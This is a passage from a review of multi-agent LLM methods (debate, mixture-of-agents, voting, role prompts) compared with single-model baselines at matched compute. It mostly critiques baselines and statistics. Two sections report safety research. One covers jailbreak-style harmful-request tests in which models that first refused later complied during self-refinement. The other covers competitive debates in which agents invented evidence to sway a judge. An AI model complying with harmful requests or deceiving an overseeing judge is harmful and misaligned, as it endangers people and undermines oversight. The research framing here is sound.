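| Strong model, samples always agree | 80.0 |
| Strong model and two independent models at 70% | 82.6 |
| Strong model and two independent models at 60% | 74.4 |
| Strong model, samples err independently | 89.6 |

The weaker models help if q is above two-thirds and hurt if it is below. In the last row, the strong model's samples are as independent of each other as samples from different models would be, and sampling the strong model three times beats both mixtures. Real models fall somewhere between the first row and the last.

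A weighted vote can avoid the loss. With independent errors, the best weight for a voter with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.39 at 80%, 0.85 at 70% and 0.41 at 60%. Two voters at 70% can outvote a model at 80%, but two at 60% cannot, so accuracy stays at 80%. Setting the weights requires a good estimate of each model's accuracy.

### What a mixed team has to beat

A mixed-model team should be compared with three baselines. One is the team's best model, sampled repeatedly on the same budget. The experimenter should choose that model using questions outside the test set, since choosing it on the test questions favours the baseline.

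A second baseline is a plain vote among the same models, with the same number of responses from each. It is as diverse as the team, so comparing the two shows whether discussion adds anything. The third is a router, a program that chooses one model for each question. If a router does as well as the team, the models' different strengths are useful but there is no need to combine their answers.

Comparing a team of different models with its average member inflates the gain. If two models score 90% and 60%, a team that scores 80% is five points above their average but ten points below the stronger model alone. Compared with the weaker model, the team is 20 points ahead. Adding a poor model also lowers the average, which makes the baseline easier to beat.

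### A gain over the average

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is the later version of the ICLR Blogposts study, which found that debate rarely beat a single chain of thought. It proposed mixing models as a remedy. It changed four existing debate methods only by picking GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random, with equal probability, for each agent response. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks.

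| Method | GPT-4o-mini only (%) | Llama only (%) | Mixed (%) | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 6.4% |
| Yin and colleagues' method | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 | 8.2% |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 | 4.0% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 | 2.7% |

The reported gains are relative increases over the average of the two single-model versions. Compared with the better of the two, mixing models adds 2.4 points to Du and colleagues' debate, 2.3 to Yin and colleagues' method and 0.3 to ChatEval, but lowers AgentVerse's score by 1.7. A single chain of thought from GPT-4o-mini averages 77.0%, slightly higher than any of the mixed debates.

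On the MATH benchmark, whether mixing models appears to help depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues report that the mixed version of Du and colleagues' debate improved on the two models' average chain-of-thought score by 29.3%. That average combines 72.9% for GPT-4o-mini with 37.1% for Llama. The mixed debate scored 71.1%, which is lower than GPT-4o-mini's score alone with one call.

A further experiment is more favourable to mixing. Du and colleagues' debate does not tell agents to reason step by step. When Zhang and colleagues added that instruction, the mixed debate averaged 82.1% on the seven benchmarks where self-consistency applies, compared with 80.4% for self-consistency with GPT-4o-mini. The mixed debate also beat the better of the two models' self-consistency scores on six of the seven benchmarks, and by 1.5 points on average across all seven. With up to 500 questions per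 benchmark, that 1.5-point lead is about 1.7 standard errors. The GPT-4o-mini debate with the same instruction averaged only 80.5%, so most of the lead came from mixing the models. Zhang and colleagues did not test a plain vote between the two models, which might have gained as much.

### The same models without the discussion

Ferreira and colleagues did run that baseline. They formed 80 teams of three different small models and compared two rounds of debate with a vote over nine independent answers, three from each model. Across four tasks, debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4% (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.5 to 1.6 points). A second sample of questions gave nearly the same result.

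Agents in mixed teams corrected each other more often. Debate overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities in mixed teams, compared with 42.9% in teams of identical agents. But voting also benefits from using different models, and the vote used six fresh answers where debate used six revised ones.

The result depended somewhat on the team. Debate scored 0.4 points higher than the vote when all three models were strong, and the two tied in five-agent teams drawn from four models. Debate beat the vote by 2.8 points on MMLU in five-agent teams with two copies of their weakest model. This was its only clear win among 20 combinations of team type and task.

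In the three-model teams, weighting votes by each model's accuracy widened voting's lead over debate from 1.0 to 1.35 points. However, the log(p/(1 − p)) formula backfired because it gives a negative weight to any model whose accuracy p is below 50%, even on a five-option question, where guessing scores 20%. With K options, the weight should be log(p(K − 1)/(1 − p)), which is zero at the guessing rate.

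Some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by at least ten points. In those cases, debate gained 13.5 points on average and voting gained 16.4. But the best member answered only once in this comparison, and a vote over nine of its answers might close part of the gap.

### Sampling the best model instead

Mixture-of-agents was designed to benefit from combining different models. Wang and colleagues reported that a system built only from open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. The benchmark uses a GPT-4 judge to compare each response with GPT-4's reference answer, and the score is a length-adjusted win rate. The higher score shows that the system as a whole was strong, but it doesn't establish that mixing models was the reason.

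In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared mixed-model and single-model versions of a two-layer system. The system scored 59.1% when six different models each wrote a first-layer response, and 65.7% when all six responses came from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the best of those models. Both versions used the same aggregator. On their own, the six models averaged 37.3%, and WizardLM scored 53.1%.

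Wang and colleagues had run a similar single-proposer test and got a different result. They did not name the proposer, and Li and colleagues suggest it may have been a weaker one. If so, that test compared the mixture with an ordinary member instead of the best one.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues used three small models, each strongest on a different benchmark: MMLU, MATH or CRUX, which tests whether a model can predict what code does. They tried 13 mixtures of six proposers. On each benchmark, six samples from the strongest model beat every mixture, but the lead over the best mixture was only 0.1 points on MMLU and 0.8 on MATH, versus 3.8 on CRUX.

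This baseline requires knowing which benchmark a question comes from. Without that information, the natural choice is the model with the best overall average, and six samples from it scored 59.7% over the three benchmarks. Two mixtures did slightly better, at 59.9% and 60.0%. But a router that sent each question to the right specialist would score 61.7% with a single answer, more than any mixture achieved with seven responses. Mathematics, code and exam questions should be easy to tell apart, so the specialist baseline is realistic here. It would be less realistic if the models' strengths did not correspond to such easily recognized types of question.

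Li and colleagues also measured how much variety itself contributes. Using about 70 combinations of models and temperatures per benchmark, they modeled the system's accuracy as a function of the proposers' average accuracy and the variety of their responses. An increase of one standard deviation in average accuracy went with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the benchmark, while the same increase in variety went with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points. Variety therefore helps if average accuracy stays the same, but adding a weaker model usually lowers that average.

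Adding a second model after combining 30 samples from Qwen2-7B on MMLU showed the same trade-off. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as accurate as Qwen2-7B, raised the score by about two points, while a model five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

### Discussion in unequal teams

If one model is much better than the rest, the others can outvote it even when it is right, but discussion might let it persuade them. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested this with teams of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. They compared a vote over the initial answers with a vote after two rounds of debate, using five samples of 100 questions per task. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after the debate.

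| Team | CommonsenseQA (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Across the seven mixed teams and three tasks, debate was less accurate than voting in 15 of 21 comparisons, even though debate used nine responses and voting used three. Some of the improvements came in teams where weaker models could outvote the only GPT-4o-mini. But one answer from GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8%, 82.6% and 93.2% on the three tasks, and only one of the 15 debate results from mixed teams that included this model was higher. That result was 94.6% on GSM8K, from a team of two copies of GPT-4o-mini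 and one Llama.

Wynn and colleagues also tried to discourage agents from agreeing for the sake of agreement by telling them they would earn a payoff for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce how often the agents abandoned correct answers.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) used stronger and more varied models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In each team, four different models answered separately, held four rounds of open discussion and then voted. The tests included SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard academic ones.

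| Benchmark | Average member (%) | Vote without discussion (%) | Team discussion (%) | Best member (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 77.3 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.3 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 |
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.6 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 |

On average, the discussing team scores 10.5 points above its average member, 5.8 above the vote and 3.0 below its best member. With 100 questions per benchmark, that 3.0-point deficit is only about one standard error, so the team may be as good as its best member. However, the team uses at least 24 responses, while the best member uses one.

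Discussion clearly beats voting on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 scored 29% and its three teammates scored between 12.5% and 15%. Most of the votes come from the weaker models, while discussion recovers nearly all of GPT-5's advantage. Ferreira and colleagues found discussion slightly harmful in teams whose models were usually closer in ability.

Pappu and colleagues report much larger shortfalls, from 6.3% to 41.1%, because they compare the team with the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly. A team could reach that score only if it knew which member to trust on each question. In another condition, they told the team which agent was the expert on each question, and the team beat its best member on four of the five benchmarks. But they had identified the experts from the correct answers, so this condition has the same flaw as the oracle labels in the self-correction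 studies.

In a separate experiment on why teams fail to use an expert, Pappu and colleagues had four small-model agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and gave one agent the reasoning behind NASA's own ranking. The score is the total distance between the team's ranking and NASA's, so lower is better. The informed agent scored about 15 alone, but the team scored 25, even though the other agents were told who the expert was and instructed not to compromise. When all four agents had the information, the team scored 16, so discussion alone was not the problem. Teams did worse when members proposed middle positions and better when they deferred to the expert. The task may exaggerate how much compromising hurts on ordinary questions, because agents can compromise on a ranking but not between two multiple-choice answers.

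### Different roles for one model

Role prompts are a simpler way to seek diversity. For example, the experimenter tells one copy of a model that it is a doctor and another that it is a lawyer. The copies still have the same training, so this helps only if the prompts lead them to make different mistakes without making each copy worse.

Choi and colleagues gave five copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, which for GSM8K were assistant, mathematician, lawyer, economist and programmer. The roles lowered the average single-agent score from 87.1% to 80.5%, but a vote still scored 93.7%, compared with 94.0% without roles. The best debate setting scored 89.0%. Comparing the vote with the average role-playing agent would show a 13-point gain, even though the roles didn't improve the vote's score.

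Roles did better on professional medicine, where they included a doctor and a psychologist. With roles, the vote's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 82.4%, and the best debate setting's rose from 81.6% to 84.2%. Debate still led the vote, but by only five questions out of 272.

Ferreira and colleagues ran a larger test with 50 unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. They measured how much each model's internal representations of the persona descriptions differed, then built teams of three that ranged from nearly identical personas to the most different. If diversity is what makes debate work, the most varied teams should beat ordinary debate, and nearly identical personas should make little difference.

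Teams with nearly identical personas did worst, scoring 4.3 points lower than debate without personas on GSM8K, 4.2 lower on MMLU and 7.3 lower on CommonsenseQA. Teams with the most varied personas recovered part of this loss, including 2.9 points on MMLU. Persona variety was almost unrelated to how often the agents' first answers disagreed, so the persona prompts did not produce the independent errors that make voting more accurate.

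These personas had little to do with the tasks, so the result does not rule out a benefit from relevant roles, such as a doctor for medical questions. The penalty was smaller for more capable models. With Llama 4 Scout, the largest of the 23 models, the most varied persona teams beat nine-sample self-consistency by four points on MMLU and two on CommonsenseQA, but each test had only 100 questions.

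## Which matched comparisons favour multi-agent methods?

Some comparisons at a matched budget favour multi-agent methods. In the most thorough one, mixture-of-agents beat self-consistency by 2.7 points on exam questions, and debate beat it by 1.3. Other researchers report advantages for debate on very hard mathematics, harmful requests and finding errors in another model's work. Most of these leads are small compared with the noise, and the larger ones come from systems that differ from their baselines in other ways besides the exchange between agents.

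### Thirty-four ways to spend the budget

Wunderlich and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions in 34 configurations. All agents were copies of this model. The table gives the best configuration of each method, and its round counts exclude the initial answers.

| Method | Configurations tried | Best configuration | Responses | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | | One answer | 1 | 64.3 |
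| Self-consistency | 4 | Ten samples | 10 | 68.7 |
| Debate | 12 | Four agents, one round | 8 | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 15 | Five proposers, four layers | 16 | 71.4 |

The other three configurations tested self-refinement, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer. It scored below a single chain of thought.

Self-consistency scored no higher with 20 samples than with ten, so a bigger budget would not have helped it. Mixture-of-agents got ahead with only four responses, scoring 70.1% with three proposers and two layers. This may be because the aggregator can use the reasoning in the responses, whereas a vote uses only their final letters.

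Wunderlich and colleagues matched the methods by estimated run time. With the hardware they assumed (eight Nvidia A100 processors), their formulas reduce to

time to read = 2P × T_in / F

time to write = (T_out / B) × M / W.

Here P is the number of parameters, T_in and T_out are the numbers of tokens read and written, and F is the arithmetic speed. M is the size of the model in memory, W is the speed of memory transfer, and B is the number of requests that share each transfer, set at 16. Reading a token then takes about 0.014 milliseconds and writing one about 0.18, roughly twelve times as long. By this measure, a debate with three agents, two rounds, a 100-token question and 300-token answers takes as much processing time as 10 independent samples. The same debate is equivalent to 12 samples by price and 22 by total tokens.

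The estimate favours debate in several ways. It omits the time later rounds spend waiting for earlier ones, and the memory traffic for stored results, which grows with debate's long contexts. Larger batches would also make reading count for more relative to writing, about a third as much with 64 requests per batch. But a stricter unit would only give self-consistency more samples, and self-consistency had already stopped improving on these questions.

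Adding agents helped debate more than adding rounds. Accuracy rose up to four agents and fell with five. Extra rounds hurt two-agent debates and made no noticeable difference to larger ones. They sometimes helped on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but the best debate always had a single exchange. Mixture-of-agents improved with more proposers and more layers, and did best with one more proposer than layers. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that it handles extra layers better than debate handles extra rounds because its agents don't carry all the earlier exchanges in their contexts.

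### How firm is the lead?

Mixture-of-agents answered 27 more questions correctly than self-consistency. If the two scores were independent, that lead would be about 1.3 standard errors, and debate's lead of 13 questions would be 0.6.

The multi-agent methods also had more configurations from which to pick a best score, which raises that score by chance. If every configuration were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of 15 would beat the best of four by about one point on average, and the best of 12 would beat it by about 0.9. The real effect is probably smaller, because all the configurations answered the same questions and their scores therefore tended to rise and fall together. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain all of the 2.7-point lead, but it could account for much of debate's 1.3-point lead.

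Wunderlich and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error overlap, but reply that the pattern recurs in similar configurations, on BBH and with the smaller 8B model. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that one configuration got lucky, since similar ones would not then be expected to do well too. It is a weaker defence against the charge that the questions were unrepresentative, since such questions could favour all the mixtures at once. BBH is a better check on that because its questions are different. On BBH and with the 8B model, two of the three configurations with one more proposer than layers were on the Pareto front, compared with all three in the original test.

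A paired comparison on new questions would be more conclusive. The experimenter would choose one configuration of each method from the existing results and run both on the same new questions. If exactly one method was right on 100 of 1,000 questions, a net lead of 27 questions would be 2.7 standard errors. If exactly one was right on 200, the same lead would be 1.9 standard errors. Using new questions would also remove the advantage a method gets from having had more configurations tried.

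Even if the lead is real, the choice of model matters more. Every configuration of the 8B model scored below 53%, including the largest, which used more compute than a single answer from the 70B model, which scored 64.3%. Replacing the proposers in the best mixture with 8B models cut its score from 71.4% to 52.9%, whereas replacing only the aggregator cut it to 69.6%. Wunderlich and colleagues did not test reasoning models and leave open whether such models would change the ranking.

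### Harder problems and weaker models

A group of agents might be most useful on questions that one agent usually gets wrong. Wunderlich and colleagues had the model answer each question 20 times, and called a question hard if less than 25% of the answers were right and easy if more than 75% were. Using 15 to 20 times the compute of one chain of thought raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard questions, from 53.0% to 61.5% on medium ones and from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy ones. These figures average over all the methods, including self-consistency, so they are evidence for using more compute on hard questions, but not for using it on interaction between agents.

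*Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with voting at different levels of difficulty, allowing each method at most 16 responses per problem. It used MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, a much harder contest. The debates in the table have eight agents and one round.

| Model | MATH500: vote (%) | MATH500: debate (%) | AIME: vote (%) | AIME: debate (%) |
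|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1 | 72.0 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 80.2 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1 | 82.3 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4 | 78.8 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 79.2 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that debate becomes relatively more useful as problems get harder and models get weaker. The AIME results fit that conclusion, but none of the gaps is larger than two problems out of 60. They write that debate doubled the 3B model's AIME score, but the best debate result was 11.1%, up from 8.9%. The 1.5B model's score did double, but the gain was little more than one problem. Averaging over three runs reduces the run-to-run variation in the open models' scores, but the sample is still only 60 problems.

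The compute matching is also loose. Debates ended early if all the agents agreed, so they may often have used fewer than 16 responses, but their later responses required the model to process more text. On MATH500, debate did better the more it resembled plain sampling. With the same maximum number of responses, the 7B model scored 76.0% with two agents, 78.1% with four and 80.2% with eight, while a vote among responses generated without any exchange scored 81.3%.

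One result suggests how debate could beat voting on hard problems. When four copies of the 3B model debated MATH500 problems and only one started with the right answer, the group still finished with it 64% of the time, whereas a vote would usually have missed it. Hao and colleagues had found that GPT-4o was only 14% accurate when one peer was right and three shared the same wrong answer. Wrong answers to open-ended mathematics problems are more likely to differ from one another, so a lone correct agent may not face a majority that agrees on one wrong answer.

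### Refusing harmful requests

A majority vote can't combine replies to harmful requests, so Yang and colleagues compared debate with a single reply and with self-refinement. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful reply.

Debate among copies of one model usually increased the number of harmful replies. Most of the Qwen models gave more of them after debate than when they answered once, although the 14B model gave fewer. Self-refinement produced even more than debate. The prompts contained no safety instructions, and a model that had first refused a request sometimes answered it when trying to improve its reply.

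Teams of different models did better. Their attack success rate usually approached that of the safest member, and a team of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B eventually had a lower rate than either model. On mathematics, the strongest model could already solve most of the problems the others solved, but on harmful requests the safest model sometimes failed where another model refused. When the safest model read that refusal, it often refused too.

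*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety system in which a mixed team of three models answer a harmful request, read one another's answers and revise their own. In the most effective version, another agent asks probing questions. The system can also store written lessons from past failures and add the most relevant ones to later prompts. A separate safety model, LlamaGuard, labels every response as safe or unsafe.

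The baselines were a single answer, self-revision without guidance, self-critique under written safety rules, and best-of-n sampling. The table gives the share of unsafe responses on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, averaged over all rounds. The first team used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the second used Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | First team (%) | Second team (%) |
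|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Self-revision | 32.9 | 37.0 |
| Debate | 28.8 | 34.7 |
| Debate with questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 |
| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4 | 8.3 |
| Debate with questioner and stored lessons | 15.2 | 6.4 |

Self-critique produced about 35% fewer tokens than debate, so Asad and colleagues also gave it extra revisions until it produced nearly as many. Debate still gave fewer unsafe responses after three rounds. Qwen needed up to nine self-critiques to come close to debate's results, and some models stopped improving or got worse with repeated self-critique.

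The debaters in this test appear to have had the stored lessons. Without them, debate did far worse than self-critique on HarmBench, with 28.6% of Qwen's responses unsafe after debate and 8.5% after self-critique. A further experiment varied the lessons and the debate separately, and 36.8% of responses were unsafe with neither. Three rounds of debate (counting the initial answers) reduced this to 28.9%, the lessons alone reduced it to 16.5%, and the two together reduced it to 11.7%. The lessons therefore accounted for most of the reduction, and a single agent could use them too. Self-critique with the same stored lessons would be a fairer baseline than self-critique with fixed rules. Matching the methods on output also doesn't count the text that debaters read or the compute used to collect the lessons.

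Two other results are better evidence that the exchange itself helps. On CoSafe, where the harmful request is spread over a conversation, 4.5% of the first team's responses were unsafe after debate with a questioner but no lessons, compared with 7.0% after self-revision and 8.1% after self-critique. On HarmBench, Asad and colleagues drew five independent answers from each model in the second team and counted a request as safe if any of the five was safe. Even with this perfect selection, 29.7% of requests counted as unsafe, slightly more than the 28.9% for debate with a questioner. Debate seems to have led the models to safe answers that they rarely gave on their own.

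A mixed team should also be safer than its safest member working alone, but plain debate did not meet this standard. In the first team, Mistral's unsafe share was lower in debate (37.2%) than under self-revision (48.5%), but Llama's was higher (21.3% compared with 19.1%). Anyone able to choose the model would have had safer results with Llama revising alone.

### Can better incentives fix debate?

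Chen and colleagues attribute debate's failures to the agents' incentives and model the problem mathematically. In their set-up, two debaters discuss whether another model's response contains an error, and a judge decides.

In a competitive debate, each debater succeeds if the judge picks its side, whether or not that side is right. Game theorists call this cheap talk, because the debaters face no penalty for what they say and have their own reasons for saying it. In one possible outcome, called a babbling equilibrium, the messages are unrelated to the truth and the judge does best to ignore them. At worst, an ideal judge is therefore as accurate as it would be without the debate. Real judges don't ignore misleading messages, so they can do worse. Chen and colleagues found invented evidence and overconfident claims in these debates, though they note that competitive debate has helped judges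 in other experiments.

In a consensus-seeking debate, the agents drop points on which they disagree. The judge sees only the points they agree on, which cannot contain more information about the correct verdict than everything the agents could have told it. An ideal judge becomes less accurate whenever the dropped points would have corrected its verdict.

The proposed remedy is collaborative debate. In the theoretical model, a debater's payoff is the amount of information its message adds about the correct verdict. In practice, the agents receive only instructions to support claims with quotations, point out what the other debater missed, look for weaknesses in their own claims and state their confidence. A program checks that the quotations are exact. The debate takes place only if the first two verdicts differ.

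The proof that this design is better assumes that the messages are informative, which experiments have to establish. It also compares debate with a judge who sees only the initial responses, so it doesn't show whether extra samples would help more than debate.

Chen and colleagues tested the designs on responses by GPT-4 to three kinds of task. They scored them by F2, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of errors caught) and gives recall more weight:

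F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

The table gives average F2 scores over ten runs. The first model in each pair also acts as the judge.

| Pair | Better model alone (%) | Competitive (%) | Consensus (%) | Collaborative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
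| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate lowers scores sharply here, while collaborative debate scores highest of the three designs with every pair of models. Collaborative debate beats the better model in the pair by two to three points in three of the four rows and loses to it in the remaining row, where the other model is much weaker.

The single models in this table answer only once, but Chen and colleagues also ran comparisons at equal compute. At about 14,700 tokens per question, collaborative debate beat self-consistency with 14 samples from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama. It also beat a vote between the two models with up to 28 calls, a baseline that many papers on mixed teams omit. This is among the best matched evidence for debate. The vote levelled off at about 82%, while debate averaged 83.5% over ten runs, a lead of roughly 1.5 points.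 The lead is about four points if one instead uses debate's 86.3% from a single run at temperature zero. Some of the lead may come from the instructions to quote evidence and look for weaknesses, which a single agent could also follow.

The choice of F2 also complicates the comparison, because F2 penalises false alarms only lightly. Judging by the scores from the single run on one task, collaborative debate caught every error, but more than a third of its alarms were false. If 60% of the responses contained errors, a program that flagged every response would score 88.2% on F2, higher than the average of any model or debate on these GPT-4 responses. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, collaborative debate led GPT-4o-mini by only 1.4 points, 76.3% to 74.9%.

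Outside error detection, Chen and colleagues matched the number of calls and used two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With 16 calls on GSM8K, collaborative debate scored 90.6% and self-consistency with Qwen scored 90.8%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, debate solved six with 16 calls and self-consistency solved four, but with four or eight calls debate solved one fewer than self-consistency. The largest difference was on harmful requests, where the attack success rate with eight calls was 0.3% for collaborative debate and 15.3% for Llama alone, which was safer than Qwen alone. The measure includes only harmful requests, so a system that refused every request would score 0%.

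## Do several agents beat one model that thinks for longer?

Several agents usually don't beat one model that thinks for longer if both have the same limit on thinking tokens. Earlier models tended to stop after a few hundred tokens, so the simplest way to use a larger budget was to sample again, as self-consistency does. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, so an experimenter can instead put the whole budget into one chain. A debate that uses 1,000 thinking tokens for each of nine responses can therefore be compared with two single-agent baselines, a vote over nine chains of 1,000 tokens each and one chain of up to 9,000 tokens.

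A model that reasons in one long chain can refer back to all its earlier steps and correct them. But an early mistake can lead to errors in every later step, whereas separate chains can contain different mistakes.

### Five teams against one chain

Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five kinds of team, capping thinking at 100 to 10,000 tokens per question. The questions came from FRAMES and from MuSiQue, using only the MuSiQue questions that require four linked facts. The printed prompts contain no source documents, so the models had to recall the facts from training. The models were Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

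The single agent had the whole budget for one call. The teams divided it among their agents:

- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, a worker handles each step and passes on its result, and an aggregator gives the answer.
- Subtasks: a planner picks independent subtasks, which workers solve at the same time.
- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each work on the whole question.
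- Debate: two agents answer and then criticise each other's answers, and a judge picks one of the revised answers.
- Ensemble: a judge picks one of several independent answers.

The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Cap (thinking tokens) | Single (%) | Sequential (%) | Subtasks (%) | Roles (%) | Debate (%) | Ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
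| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent has the highest average at budgets of 500 tokens and above. It leads debate by three points at 1,000 tokens but by only 0.6 at 10,000. Dividing a small budget leaves each agent too few tokens to reason with, and this matters less as the budget grows. Like Qwen on FRAMES, DeepSeek used far fewer tokens alone than in debate on MuSiQue at the 10,000-token cap (724 against 2,506), but it scored 5.7 points higher alone.

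The reported confidence intervals are too narrow to use for judging these gaps. With 1,175 MuSiQue questions, a score of 26% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, but Tran and Kiela give a range of 26.0% to 27.1% for one such score. Their paired counts are more useful. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 MuSiQue questions and only the sequential team was right on 72, a difference of 3.7 standard errors. With Qwen, the counts were 96 and 60, a difference of 2.9 standard errors.

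Tran and Kiela also tested two reworded versions of the MuSiQue questions, one with common phrases changed by rule and one with each question completely rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The single agent still beat the sequential team in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 to 6.0 points. Most scores fell slightly after the light rewording but rose after the full rewrite. Flash working alone at 1,000 tokens, for example, went from 33.1% to 35.8%. Tran and Kiela take this as a sign that the models had memorised the original questions. But memorisation would more likely make fully rewritten questions harder, so the rewrite may have raised scores by making awkward questions clearer.

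These checks provide little evidence about debate. Tran and Kiela used the sequential team for most of their closer analysis because it most resembles a single chain, but at 5,000 and 10,000 tokens it was the least accurate of the five teams. Their version of debate is also minimal, since each critic sees the other agent's final answer but not its reasoning.

### Where debate came out ahead

At the 100-token cap, debate leads the single agent by eight points. The average lead is 2.2 points on the open models, which kept to the cap, and 13.8 points on the Gemini models.

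Gemini 2.5 Pro could not stay within the thinking-token cap when it worked in a team. Google's documentation lists a minimum thinking budget of 128 tokens per call for this model, and a debate makes several calls. On FRAMES, Pro scored 36.8% with 84 thinking tokens when working alone and 64.9% with 317 in debate. Raising the cap to 500 barely changed the number of tokens used in debate, which was 315. This suggests that debate's token use had depended on the minimum rather than the cap.

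This fault doesn't explain all of debate's advantage. At the 500-token cap on FRAMES, Pro scored 66.0% in debate using those 315 tokens and 60.0% alone using 494. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored higher again, 68.0% to 63.8%.

Results at very small budgets may reflect interrupted reasoning more than teamwork. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens. With thinking on, 98.6% of responses hit the limit and accuracy was 18.0%, compared with 87.5% with thinking off. The limit covered both the thinking and the answer, so it was stricter than a cap on thinking alone.

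The more lasting exception is debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue. The table also includes a version of the single agent prompted to think for longer.

| Cap (thinking tokens) | Single (%) | Single, longer-thinking prompt (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.1 | 42.3 | 43.5 |
| 1,000 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 44.4 |
| 2,000 | 41.2 | 44.9 | 44.8 |
| 5,000 | 41.9 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.8 | 43.6 | 45.8 |

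Debate beats the ordinary single agent at every cap, by 3.8 points on average. If we treat the scores as independent, each lead is about 1.5 to 2.5 standard errors. The longer-thinking prompt cuts the average lead to 1.6 points. At the largest cap, debate used 6,615 thinking tokens, compared with 1,522 for the ordinary single agent and 2,199 for the single agent with the longer-thinking prompt, so debate's remaining lead may come from using more tokens.

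The prompt tells the model to look for ambiguities, propose at least two interpretations, choose the most likely one and then answer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue at the 100-token cap, it raised accuracy from 26.3% to 35.2%, while reported token use rose only from 90 to 96. That gain is more than longer thinking alone would explain, so the instructions themselves must have helped, much as better first prompts did in Huang and colleagues' self-correction tests. But at 1,000 tokens, the prompt lowered Qwen's MuSiQue score from 26.0% to 23.1% and Flash's FRAMES score from 55.1% to 48.4%.

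### What Gemini's token counts measure

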